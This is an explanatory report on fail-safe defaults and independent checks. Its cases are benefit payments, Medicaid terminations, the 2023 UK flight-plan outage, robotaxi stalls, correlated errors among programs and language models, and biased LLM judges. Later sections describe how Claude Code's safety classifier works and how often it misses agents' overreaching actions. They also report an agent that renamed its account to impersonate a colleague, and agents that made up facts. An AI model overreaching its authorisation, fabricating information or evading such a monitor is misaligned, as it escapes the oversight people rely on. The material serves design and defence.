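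| Continue in a reduced mode | Traffic lights flash red and drivers take turns | The reduced mode may be too slow for the demand |

### How to choose a default

For each possible default, the designer should list who it would harm, how badly, and how much of the harm could be undone. The designer should then estimate how often the default will trigger on an ordinary day and on the worst plausible day, because the best default can differ between the two.

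Suppose the agency in the earlier examples also pays benefits. Before each $300 payment, its program sends the claimant's bank a request to confirm who owns the account. If the bank does not answer, the program can pay anyway or hold the payment until a caseworker decides whether to pay.

If 5% of unconfirmed payments would go to the wrong person and the agency would never recover them, paying without confirmation costs an average of $15 per payment. Holding a payment costs the claimant an average of $10 a day in late fees and borrowing. Caseworkers can settle 100 held payments a day.

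| Unconfirmed payments in one day | Average wait if held | Cost of holding them all | Cost of paying them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 day | $500 | $750 |
| 200 | 1.5 days | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 2,000 | 10.5 days | $210,000 | $30,000 |

Holding payments is the better default when 50 are unconfirmed, but when 2,000 are unconfirmed, it costs seven times as much as paying them. In an outage that large, the agency should hold the 100 most doubtful payments and make the other 1,900, which is the cheapest response. A held payment costs $10 if a caseworker settles it on the first day, less than the $15 cost of making it without confirmation, but $20 if it waits until the second day.

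A large outage also changes what a failed check means. One unconfirmed account may be a sign of fraud, but when a bank's computers are down, all its customers' accounts are unconfirmed. The share of wrong payments would then be closer to the share among ordinary payments, which lowers the cost of paying further. But fraudsters may learn that the agency pays during outages, so it should cap each unconfirmed payment and check the accounts afterwards.

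These sums give a dollar lost by the agency the same weight as a dollar lost by a claimant. The agency can spread its losses over thousands of payments, but a loss may leave a claimant unable to buy food, so giving claimants' losses more weight would be reasonable.

### Refusing food when a fingerprint does not match

India's Public Distribution System provides subsidised food through local ration shops. In the state of Jharkhand, the government began requiring people to prove their identity biometrically, for example with a fingerprint, before collecting their rations. If authentication failed, the default was to refuse the ration.

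Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied these reforms in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, using a large randomised experiment and natural experiments. They found that corruption fell, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

The economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors dispute how the researchers presented the gains. In Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, they argue that the study produced no experimental evidence that biometric checks reduced leakage, meaning government-supplied food that never reaches the intended households. If they are right, the evidence that corruption fell depends on the weaker, non-randomised comparisons.

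The two kinds of harm also fall on different people. Leakage costs the government money, while wrongly refusing a ration leaves a poor household without food. The government could deliver the missing grain later, but the family would already have gone hungry or borrowed money to eat.

A less harmful default would be to hand over the ration, record that authentication had failed and check the household's identity later. A dishonest shopkeeper could abuse this by reporting failures for customers who never came, but the government could look for this by comparing shops. If most shops report failures for 2% of customers and one reports 30%, an inspector should visit that shop to find the cause, which could be fraud or a broken scanner. Customers would still receive food during the investigation.

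### Ending health coverage when nobody returns a form

Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP) covers many children whose families earn somewhat more. States normally check each year whether members still qualify. They paused full checks during the pandemic and resumed them in 2023.

A state must first try to renew coverage automatically, using data it already has, such as wage records. If the data are insufficient, it sends the member a form. A member who does not return the form loses coverage, which officials call a procedural termination. Not responding therefore leads to the more harmful outcome, as it did in Michigan's MIDAS program and in Robodebt, which made people disprove a debt.

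In many states, a fault in the automatic check triggered this default for people whose eligibility the state could already confirm. CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), a letter from the federal agency that oversees both programmes, explains that some states ran the check on whole households. The rules require a separate check for each person because income limits differ. In most states, the limit for the relevant group of adults is at or below 133% of the federal poverty level, while the median limit for children is 255%.

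Suppose a household earns 160% of the poverty level. The child qualifies in every state, since the lowest income limit for children is 170%, but the state may need more information about the parent. A correct system would renew the child's coverage and send a form about the parent. The faulty systems sent forms about both and, if nobody replied, ended coverage for both.

The default applied very often. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance* (2025) found that 27 million people, about a third of members, lost coverage after eligibility checks resumed. According to ANCOR (2025), an association of disability service providers, GAO found that 70% of these removals, or about 19 million, were for procedural reasons, such as a missing form. Some of those people may no longer have qualified or may have had other insurance. But a missing form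 is weak evidence that someone is ineligible. TechTarget notes that eligible people often never receive the form, find it confusing or cannot work out which documents to send.

CMS's letter of 30 August 2023 told states with the fault to do four things:

1. Pause procedural terminations for the people affected.
2. Restore coverage back to the date it ended, without asking those people to prove that they had been eligible in the meantime.
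3. Correct their systems.
4. Protect people until the correction was complete, for example by checking each household by hand before removing anyone, suspending renewals, or extending coverage by up to 12 months.

CMS also set a default for states that could not tell whom the fault had affected. A state that could not quickly identify the affected individuals within a household had to restore coverage for the whole household. A state that chose to suspend renewals but could not identify the affected households had to suspend all Medicaid renewals. These rules probably kept some ineligible people covered, which CMS accepted for a limited time. States that did not comply risked losing extra federal funding.

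On 21 September, CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) announced that 30 states had reported the fault and that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage. GAO later put the numbers at 29 states and about 420,000 eligible people. Retroactive coverage can pay a medical bill, but it cannot provide treatment that someone skipped because they thought they were uninsured.

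The fault affected about 2% of the 19 million procedural removals. Correcting it did not change the default for everyone else, so an eligible person whose data were insufficient could still lose coverage because a letter never arrived. States can reduce such losses by renewing more people automatically, an approach that TechTarget's summary of a *Health Affairs* study describes as effective.

### One flight plan that stopped a national system

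On 28 August 2023, a single valid flight plan shut down the system that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control, and then its backup. The system belongs to NERL, the company that controls aircraft flying over the UK. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that the Civil Aviation Authority appointed, reconstructs what happened.

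The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It listed waypoints, which are named positions along the route, and Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, added more before passing it on. NERL's system then had to find the part of the route that crossed the UK:

1. It found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and began looking for the exit point.
2. It rejected the first two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them and they were not in the airline's original plan.
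3. The third candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
4. The system accepted DVL as the exit, so the aircraft appeared to leave the UK long before it arrived.
5. The system treated this impossible route as corrupt data and disconnected itself so that no false information could reach the controllers.
6. The backup, which ran the same software, took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too.

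All this took about 20 seconds. Staff then had to enter plans by hand, which cut capacity from about 800 an hour to 60. NERL began restricting flights at 11:00, to 360 an hour, and had lowered the limit to 30 by 13:00. The last restrictions ended at 18:03. Aviation News' *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report* gives estimates of 300,000 people with cancelled flights, 95,000 with delays of more than three hours and 300,000 with shorter delays. The panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

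The default protected safety, and the panel found no reports of safety incidents caused directly by the failure. The default's main drawback was that it stopped far more than necessary, because a problem with one plan made the system stop processing all of them.

NERL defended this choice. When a plan causes such an error, the software cannot determine whether the fault is limited to that plan or affects many others, so stopping and raising an alarm seemed safest. Frequentis Comsoft, which made the system, added that setting a message aside is risky because later messages may amend it. The panel still concluded that the system should have been designed to do more to contain such data, for example by quarantining the plan.

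Counting failed plans could address much of NERL's concern. The system could set aside the first plan that causes an error, along with any later messages about that flight, and alert staff. If a third plan failed within ten minutes, the system would stop completely. NERL's seven manual-entry terminals could together handle about 60 plans an hour, so one operator would need about seven minutes to enter the plan that was set aside. NERL told the panel that the error prevented the checks needed to remove a plan from the queue, so a separate program would have to remove it.

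A second default, in the message system that supplied the plans, prolonged the failure. This system removed a plan from its queue only after the flight-planning system finished processing it. Each time engineers reconnected the two, the message system resent the same plan, and the flight-planning system shut down again. The software had no limit on repeated attempts. A rule to set aside any message that failed twice would have broken the cycle.

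When NERL's system failed, the engineer who could perform a full restart was on call at home and needed an hour and a half to reach the site. NERL contacted the manufacturer more than four hours after the failure began, and the manufacturer estimates that it then found a solution within 30 minutes. A system that stops when it is uncertain depends on somebody being able to restart it, so the designer should include that person's travel time when estimating the harm from a stoppage.

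The reduced mode was also weakest when demand was high. Airlines change their flight plans more often during disruption, which gives the staff who type them in more work. NERL estimated that processing 80% of the normal load by hand would take about 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year, and would cause more errors. The panel agreed that the extra staff were not justified, but asked NERL to look for smaller improvements.

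Frequentis Comsoft had been asked to make the software handle duplicate waypoint codes but missed the necessary logic. The system had still processed more than 15 million plans without encountering this combination of circumstances. Such a record gives some indication of how often a default will trigger, but very little of how much harm it will do.

### When a car should stop and when it should move

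An automated car that cannot continue its journey usually defaults to stopping where it is or pulling over. Two accidents in San Francisco show that either can be harmful.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. A review commissioned by Cruise found that the taxi's software had wrongly classified the crash as a side-on collision. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that a car would stay still after a crash of this kind.

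Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision, because a car left in a traffic lane may cause another crash. After hitting a pedestrian, the car should not move until somebody has checked where the person is. The software had to recognise what it had hit to choose between the two, and it got this wrong. A default should rely as little as possible on the judgement that may just have failed. For a collision, that could mean staying still unless the car has positive evidence that nobody is close to it or underneath.

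Staying still caused problems on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed the answers. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

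The Voice of San Francisco reports company testimony that the cars at first crossed the dark junctions and continued their trips. By evening, they were making so many requests that remote staff fell behind, and some cars stayed at junctions. Waymo has not disclosed how many remote workers it has for each car, but an invented example shows how quickly a backlog can form. If staff can answer 100 requests a minute and receive 90, few cars wait long. At 120 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after an hour 1,200 cars are waiting and the next car to join the queue will wait 12 minutes.

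SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes the harm in much more detail than Waymo does. It reports that more than 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) describes company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car could have stopped several times, so the number of separate cars is uncertain.

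According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. Waymo's representative told the state regulator that cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFCTA counts at least three such cars, which fits that description, but even one can be serious when someone needs an ambulance.

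The people who could have cleared the cars also had to wait for Waymo. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's emergency hotline 31 times and emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes. The outage had overloaded both Waymo's remote staff and the hotline the city needed when those staff fell behind.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that automated vehicles generally stop and request remote help when they cannot determine what to do. He saw the stoppage as a failure of operational management, not of the software. This seems only partly right, because the software controlled when a car requested help and what the car did while waiting. More remote staff would have shortened the queue, and so would a rule that let cars cross without confirmation.

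That rule is also risky, because a car that crosses a dark junction without sending a request may hit someone. As a compromise, the car could wait for, say, 20 seconds and then cross if its sensors showed a clear gap. Otherwise, it would pull over at a place that left room for emergency vehicles. Waymo says it is giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross more decisively, but it gives no figures for how this changes the number of requests or the risk of a collision.

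Waymo eventually paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Sending them all back at once could have added to the congestion. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order. Coordinating this is difficult if the software treats each car as independent.

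### Testing the default at full scale

A designer who tests only whether a default triggers correctly will miss most of these problems. NERL's system disconnected itself as intended, and a Waymo car that waited for an answer was following its instructions. A default is also a decision about people, so designers need to measure how often it is wrong and estimate the harm it does. For the Medicaid rule, that means taking a random sample of people who did not return the form and finding out how many were still eligible.

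Average figures can hide the worst case. Suppose 1,000 cars run all year and each asks for help once every 100 hours. Together they make about 10 requests an hour, or 87,600 a year. If one power cut makes them all ask at once, the annual total rises by only about 1%, but staff who normally handle 10 requests an hour now have 1,000 waiting. Testing one car at a time would never reveal this, so a company should simulate the whole fleet in a blackout and measure how many cars block a road, for how long, and whether an ambulance could still get through.

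The agency can run a similar test on its payments by replaying a busy day's files with the bank connection switched off. If the program holds 2,000 payments and caseworkers can settle only 100 a day, the agency has found the problem before any claimant misses a payment. The agency should also test how the program leaves the default, including whether it retries a failed case forever and whether suddenly releasing held cases overloads the next system.

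Regulators may need to ask about these effects too. The CAA had chosen not to audit upgrades to NERL's system, partly because it judged that a failure would have little effect on safety. The panel recommended that the CAA also consider how much a backup mode would reduce air traffic capacity. It also recommended that the whole aviation sector regularly rehearse major incidents, because airlines, airports and others could have been better prepared for the disruption. The panel criticised the telephone conference system NERL used to brief them, which could not cope with the demand, and said realistic testing should have revealed this weakness.

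Such tests should also disable whatever the default relies on. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that San Francisco's power cut disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic signals, and warns that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could block emergency vehicles after an earthquake. A default that waits for a remote worker should therefore be tested with no response from the worker.

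## Adding a second automatic check that fails differently

A fail-safe default helps only if something detects that the system is wrong. When one safeguard misses an error, a second check may still catch it, but this depends on how often the two miss the same errors:

Share missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose the agency runs two automatic checks on its 100,000 repayment decisions, of which 2,000 are wrong. Each check catches 90% of the wrong decisions and wrongly flags 1% of the correct ones. If the two checks' mistakes are unrelated, the results depend on how the agency combines the checks.

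| Rule | Wrong decisions that get through | Correct decisions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Use one check | 200 | 980 |
| Block if either check flags the decision | 20 | 1,950 |
| Block only if both checks flag it | 380 | 10 |

Blocking when either check flags a decision meets the agency's target of 20, but only because the example assumes that the two checks' mistakes are unrelated. If the second check catches half of the errors that the first misses, 100 get through and the risk reduction factor is 20 instead of 100. If both miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. For example, the UK's backup flight-planning system ran the same software as the main one and shut down on the same flight plan.

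### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, different people write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. Its supporters assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

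The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times (calculated from the published test statistic). This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight versions failed together.

A second program can be reliable and still be of little use as a check on the first. Version 20, written in California, failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 overall, but it failed on all 323 inputs where Version 8, written in Virginia, also failed. Comparing their answers could have revealed Version 8's errors only where the two wrong answers differed.

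About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. Three points are on a line if the angle at one of them, between the other two, is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson attribute this to a poor understanding of geometry, not to the specification. Even the most experienced real-time programmer's version shared several faults with other versions.

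The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and its authors defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed only that the method may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it never works. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments cannot justify this assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

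Two programs can still be useful without a vote. Knight and Leveson report that two programs on different processors controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected after a set delay, and the crew could land safely without it. On part of the Swedish railways, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. As with the two sensors on the 737 MAX, a disagreement does not show which program is right, so both designs depended on a safe default.

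### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write programs from the same specification, using 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed all 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

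Most of the failures came from two of the program's 15 conditions, which required the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Agents from different companies made this mistake in different programming languages. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs written by different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

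On average, single programs failed 387 times and groups of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times, a risk reduction factor of about 3. But one program failed 10,469 times, and without it the single-program average would have been 173. Most of the benefit of voting therefore seems to have come from outvoting that program, which longer testing could also have eliminated. The worst groups still failed 419 times because their members shared a mistake.

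### How often language models share wrong answers

Language models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models answering a second set, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

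Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Buying models from two suppliers may therefore not provide two checks that fail differently.

Accurate models also agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

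CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 90% of questions and would agree on 80% by chance, CAPA is 0.10/0.20, or 0.5. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to each answer. More capable models made more similar mistakes by this measure too.

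Polling many models does not solve the problem of shared errors. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, partly because weak models had as many votes as strong ones. Some of the hardest questions also concerned a document that none of the models had received, and adding more models would not supply it.

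Two models can give the same wrong answer with high confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult questions. All three shared wrong answers with GPT-4.1 more often than chance would predict, though for one of them the difference could have been luck. The models were usually confident in these shared answers, so a rule that declines low-confidence cases would have missed many of the errors.

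Some pairs of models fail more independently than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by measuring how much space a compression program saved when it stored two models' answers together. The chance-corrected measure of shared wrong answers was 0.086 for the most different pairs and 0.167 for the most similar. Similarity in the meaning of the answers made almost no difference. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would predict, and the researchers did not test whether combining such pairs improves a system.

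### Models that grade other models

Developers often use one language model, called a judge, to grade another's answers. A judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 (1 would be perfect). After the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model graded a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a Llama model as right 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the same questions and the Llama model scored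 51%.

Judges can also favour their own answers. In a medical test in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer higher than other judges ranked that same answer. Removing the scoring guide did not weaken the effect, and telling judges who had written each answer reduced it only slightly. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports a similar tendency within a family of models that handle images and text.

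However, *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong preference among its judges for models from their own family. The size of the bias seems to depend on the model and the task, so designers should compare a judge's grades with known answers from their own cases.

### The classifier in Claude Code

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the design in March 2026. Fixed rules allow the low-risk actions described earlier, and the classifier checks the rest in up to two stages:

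1. A fast filter answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt.
2. If the filter flags the action, the same model examines it again, this time reasoning step by step.

The system blocks an action only if both stages flag it. As in the agency's example, this reduces false blocks but misses more errors.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
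| Overreaching actions missed, among 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, among 1,000 invented attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With only 52 examples of overreaching actions, meaning actions that go beyond what the user authorised, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. The examples also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any that nobody noticed. A 17% miss rate corresponds to a risk reduction factor of about 6, lower than the factor of 9 in Anthropic's later test with 1,053 people, which used obviously dangerous commands.

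In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent therefore cannot persuade it by claiming that the user already approved an action, and hostile instructions on a web page do not reach it. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was worse at catching overreach when it could also see this text. However, if the agent tries to cancel a particular job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

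Withholding this text makes the classifier more independent of the agent, but the classifier and the agent are both Claude models and may share other weaknesses. The classifier's two stages also use almost the same prompt, so a designer should not count them as two independent checks. Anthropic still advises human review for high-stakes infrastructure and acknowledges that auto mode may be a step backward for people who already review every action carefully.

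### Checks that do not use a language model

A rule engine is a program that applies a fixed list of if-then rules. The agency's earlier check for fraud findings with no overpayment is one such rule. A rule engine always gives the same answer for the same input, and people can read all its rules, but it catches only the errors someone wrote a rule for. It would work poorly for deciding whether "clean up my branches" gives an agent permission to delete shared work.

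Recomputation recalculates the answer from source records, using separately written code. Suppose the agency's main program calculates that a claimant owes $4,800. A second program finds from bank records that she received $3,900 and calculates from her payslips that she was entitled to $3,420, so she owes $480. The agency then holds the demand until somebody explains the difference. The second program must use the original records, because if it used the averaged wages that caused errors in Michigan's fraud program, it would produce the same false debt.

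A formal proof can cover every possible case. Someone translates a policy into logic, and a program called a solver searches for a case that violates it. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the policy always holds, as long as the translation's assumptions are true.

In an earlier example, the law protected the first $450 of a claimant's weekly pay. Suppose the agency's program deducts 20% from anyone who earns at least $560 a week. The solver would find that someone who earns exactly $560 loses $112 and keeps only $448. The program breaks the policy only for pay from $560 to just under $562.50, so ordinary tests could easily miss the fault. Raising the minimum to $562.50 provably fixes it, because everyone affected then keeps at least 80% of $562.50, which is $450.

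The proof does not show that the pay figure is correct or that the claimant owes anything. It also can't detect a mistake in translating the policy. Suppose the law protects pay after tax, but the translator used pay before tax. The proof would still be valid for the mistranslated policy, but a claimant who earns $600 before tax and $480 after it would lose another $120 and take home $360.

Two people can find such mistakes by translating the policy separately and having a solver look for cases where their versions give different results. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project that compared two independent specifications in this way. The solver could return the claimant who earns $600, and the agency could ask a lawyer which version is right. The comparison will miss an error if both people misread the law in the same way, so the agency should also test the translation on past cases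 with known correct outcomes.

To check a letter or a chatbot's answer, a solver also needs the facts and figures extracted from the text. If a language model extracts them, it may misread the text, and the solver will then check the wrong claim.

| Check | Errors it is good at catching | How it can repeat the main system's error |
|---|---|---|
| Second language model | Misread requests and text that contradicts a record | Both models have the same misconception |
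| Rule engine | Impossible or forbidden values | The authors of both made the same assumption |
| Recomputation | Mistakes in calculation | Both programs use the same faulty record |
| Formal proof | Rare cases in which a program breaks a written policy | The translator and the program's author misread the policy in the same way |

### Which checks reach an agent's errors

In one task, an agent can make several errors that each need a different check. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question through the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A rule against changing user accounts would have stopped the renaming. Checking the recipient would have revealed the misdirected message, and a time limit would have ended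 the wait.

For each of the 95 failed runs in their study, the researchers had a language model judge which controls could have detected and reached the original error. More than one control could apply to a run, but the model named only one as the most direct.

| Control | Share of runs it could have reached | Runs in which it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads evidence the agent did not use | 74% | 11 |
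| A task contract, which fixes the goal and the permitted actions in advance | 67% | 17 |
| Checking the agent's beliefs against its surroundings before it acts | 43% | 17 |
| A rule that stops stalled work | 40% | 14 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | 33% | 0 |
| Tests with known answers | 21% | 8 |

Recording sources was the most direct control for the largest share of errors, because 26% of the errors began when an agent made something up. An ordinary program can reject a claim that has no source, but checking whether a source supports a claim is harder.

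Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false information that had caused the problem. Going back to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated the error after going back. A check should therefore also identify the false information and remove it before the agent continues.

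These percentages are a language model's judgements, because nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The model read transcripts for evidence the agents had ignored, much as the top-rated control would, which may have favoured that control. The study covers only failed runs, so it cannot show how often each control would block correct work.

### What makes a check independent

A second check is more likely to fail differently if it differs from the main system in its data, method, authors and instructions.

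| Difference | Shared fault it helps to avoid | Example for repayment decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Different data | One wrong record misleads both | Use payslips instead of the agency's wage table |
| Different method | Both reason in the same faulty way | Check a language model's answer with arithmetic |
| Different people | Both authors have the same misunderstanding | Ask benefits specialists who did not design the main program |
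| No shared prompt or specification | One mistake in the instructions affects both | Write the check from the law itself |

These differences do not guarantee independence. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately at two universities and still made the same mistakes. So the agency should measure how many of the errors missed by the first check are caught by the second. Suppose it runs both checks on 2,000 invented cases with known errors. The first check misses 200, and the second catches 120 of those. Together they miss 80, or 4%, so their combined risk reduction factor is 25. The agency would still need a factor of 4 from its other safeguards, even if the second check caught 90% of all the errors when tested alone.

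## Adding up the safeguards and testing the result

Suppose the agency has built four automatic safeguards, which together must reduce wrong repayment decisions from 2,000 a year to the 20 it tolerates. The last column of the table covers the case in which 5% of the original errors, or 100 a year, have a cause that defeats all four.

| Safeguard | Catch rate | Errors left if the safeguards are independent | Errors left if 100 defeat all four |
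|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Input checks | 70% | 600 | 670 |
| Declining uncertain cases | 60% | 240 | 328 |
| Recalculation from payroll records | 80% | 48 | 146 |
| Separately written rules | 60% | 19.2 | 118 |

If the safeguards are independent, 2,000 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 19.2 errors remain, and the agency just meets its target. With the shared cause, the safeguards catch none of the 100 errors it affects and reduce the other 1,900 to 18.2, so about 118 remain. The risk reduction factor falls from 104 to 17.

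The shared cause could be a payroll file that lists one worker's wages under another's name. As noted earlier, this error gets past both the input checks and the program's confidence score. The recalculation uses the same file, so it repeats the error, and the amount breaks none of the legal rules.

| Change to the design | Errors left |
|---|---|
| Add a fifth safeguard that catches 60% of other errors but relies on the same file | 107 |
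| Add a fifth safeguard that catches all other errors but relies on the same file | 100 |
| Recalculate from bank records, and so catch 80% of the 100 | 38 |
| Prevent the mix-up of names | 18 |

The 60% safeguard would stop only 11 more errors. If it also blocked 1% of the 98,000 correct decisions, it would block about 90 correct decisions for each error it stopped. Preventing the mix-up would remove 100 errors, and the agency might do this by having employers identify workers by tax number. A fifth safeguard that did not rely on the payroll file would help more, but it would have to catch 83% of the remaining 118 errors to reach the target.

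The original design also has almost no margin. With 19.2 errors expected, one more error a year that got past all four safeguards would take the total above 20.

### The beta factor

Engineers measure this kind of dependence with the beta factor (β), the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its backup. For two similar safeguards that each fail with probability *p*:

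Chance that both fail ≈ β × *p* + ((1 − β) × *p*)²

If each safeguard misses 10% of errors and β is 10%, about 1.8% of errors get past both, compared with 1% if the safeguards were independent. If each misses only 1%, about 0.11% get past both, 11 times the 0.01% expected if they were independent. Shared causes therefore matter most when the individual safeguards are good.

The beta factor is still the default model for common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026). Typical values are 1% to 10% for well-designed equipment and higher for components that share an environment, design or maintenance.

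Field data suggest that engineers have often underestimated dependence. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. For seven groups of equipment, including valves and gas detectors, it recommended beta factors of 11% to 20%, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's data handbook. It concluded that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic. The results varied greatly between installations, so a general figure may be badly wrong for a particular site.

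Engineers can also estimate beta by scoring a design. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) applies one such method to software in nuclear control systems. The method adds up scores for eight features and divides the total by 51,000, giving a beta of 30% for the worst possible scores and 0.1% for the best. This is more structured than a guess, but engineers still rely on judgement to assign the scores.

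The agency assumed that 5% of all errors defeat every safeguard, whereas a beta factor is the share of one safeguard's misses that have the shared cause. The recalculation misses 480 errors a year, of which 100 have the shared cause, so its beta is 21%. The beta for declining uncertain cases, worked out the same way, is 12%. These values are close to those that Hauge and colleagues found, although valves and software fail in different ways.

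The basic formula covers only two components. Engineers adjust it for larger groups, but IGEM, the British gas engineers' institution, warns that these adjustments have no empirical basis. The agency can instead plant 1,000 errors and count how many get past all four safeguards. About 10 should get through if the safeguards are independent, and about 59 if 5% of the errors have the shared cause. But the test will reveal that cause only if the planted errors include wages under the wrong name.

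### How many cases a claim needs

Twenty wrong decisions in 100,000 is a rate of 1 in 5,000. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, the agency must check about 15,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors.

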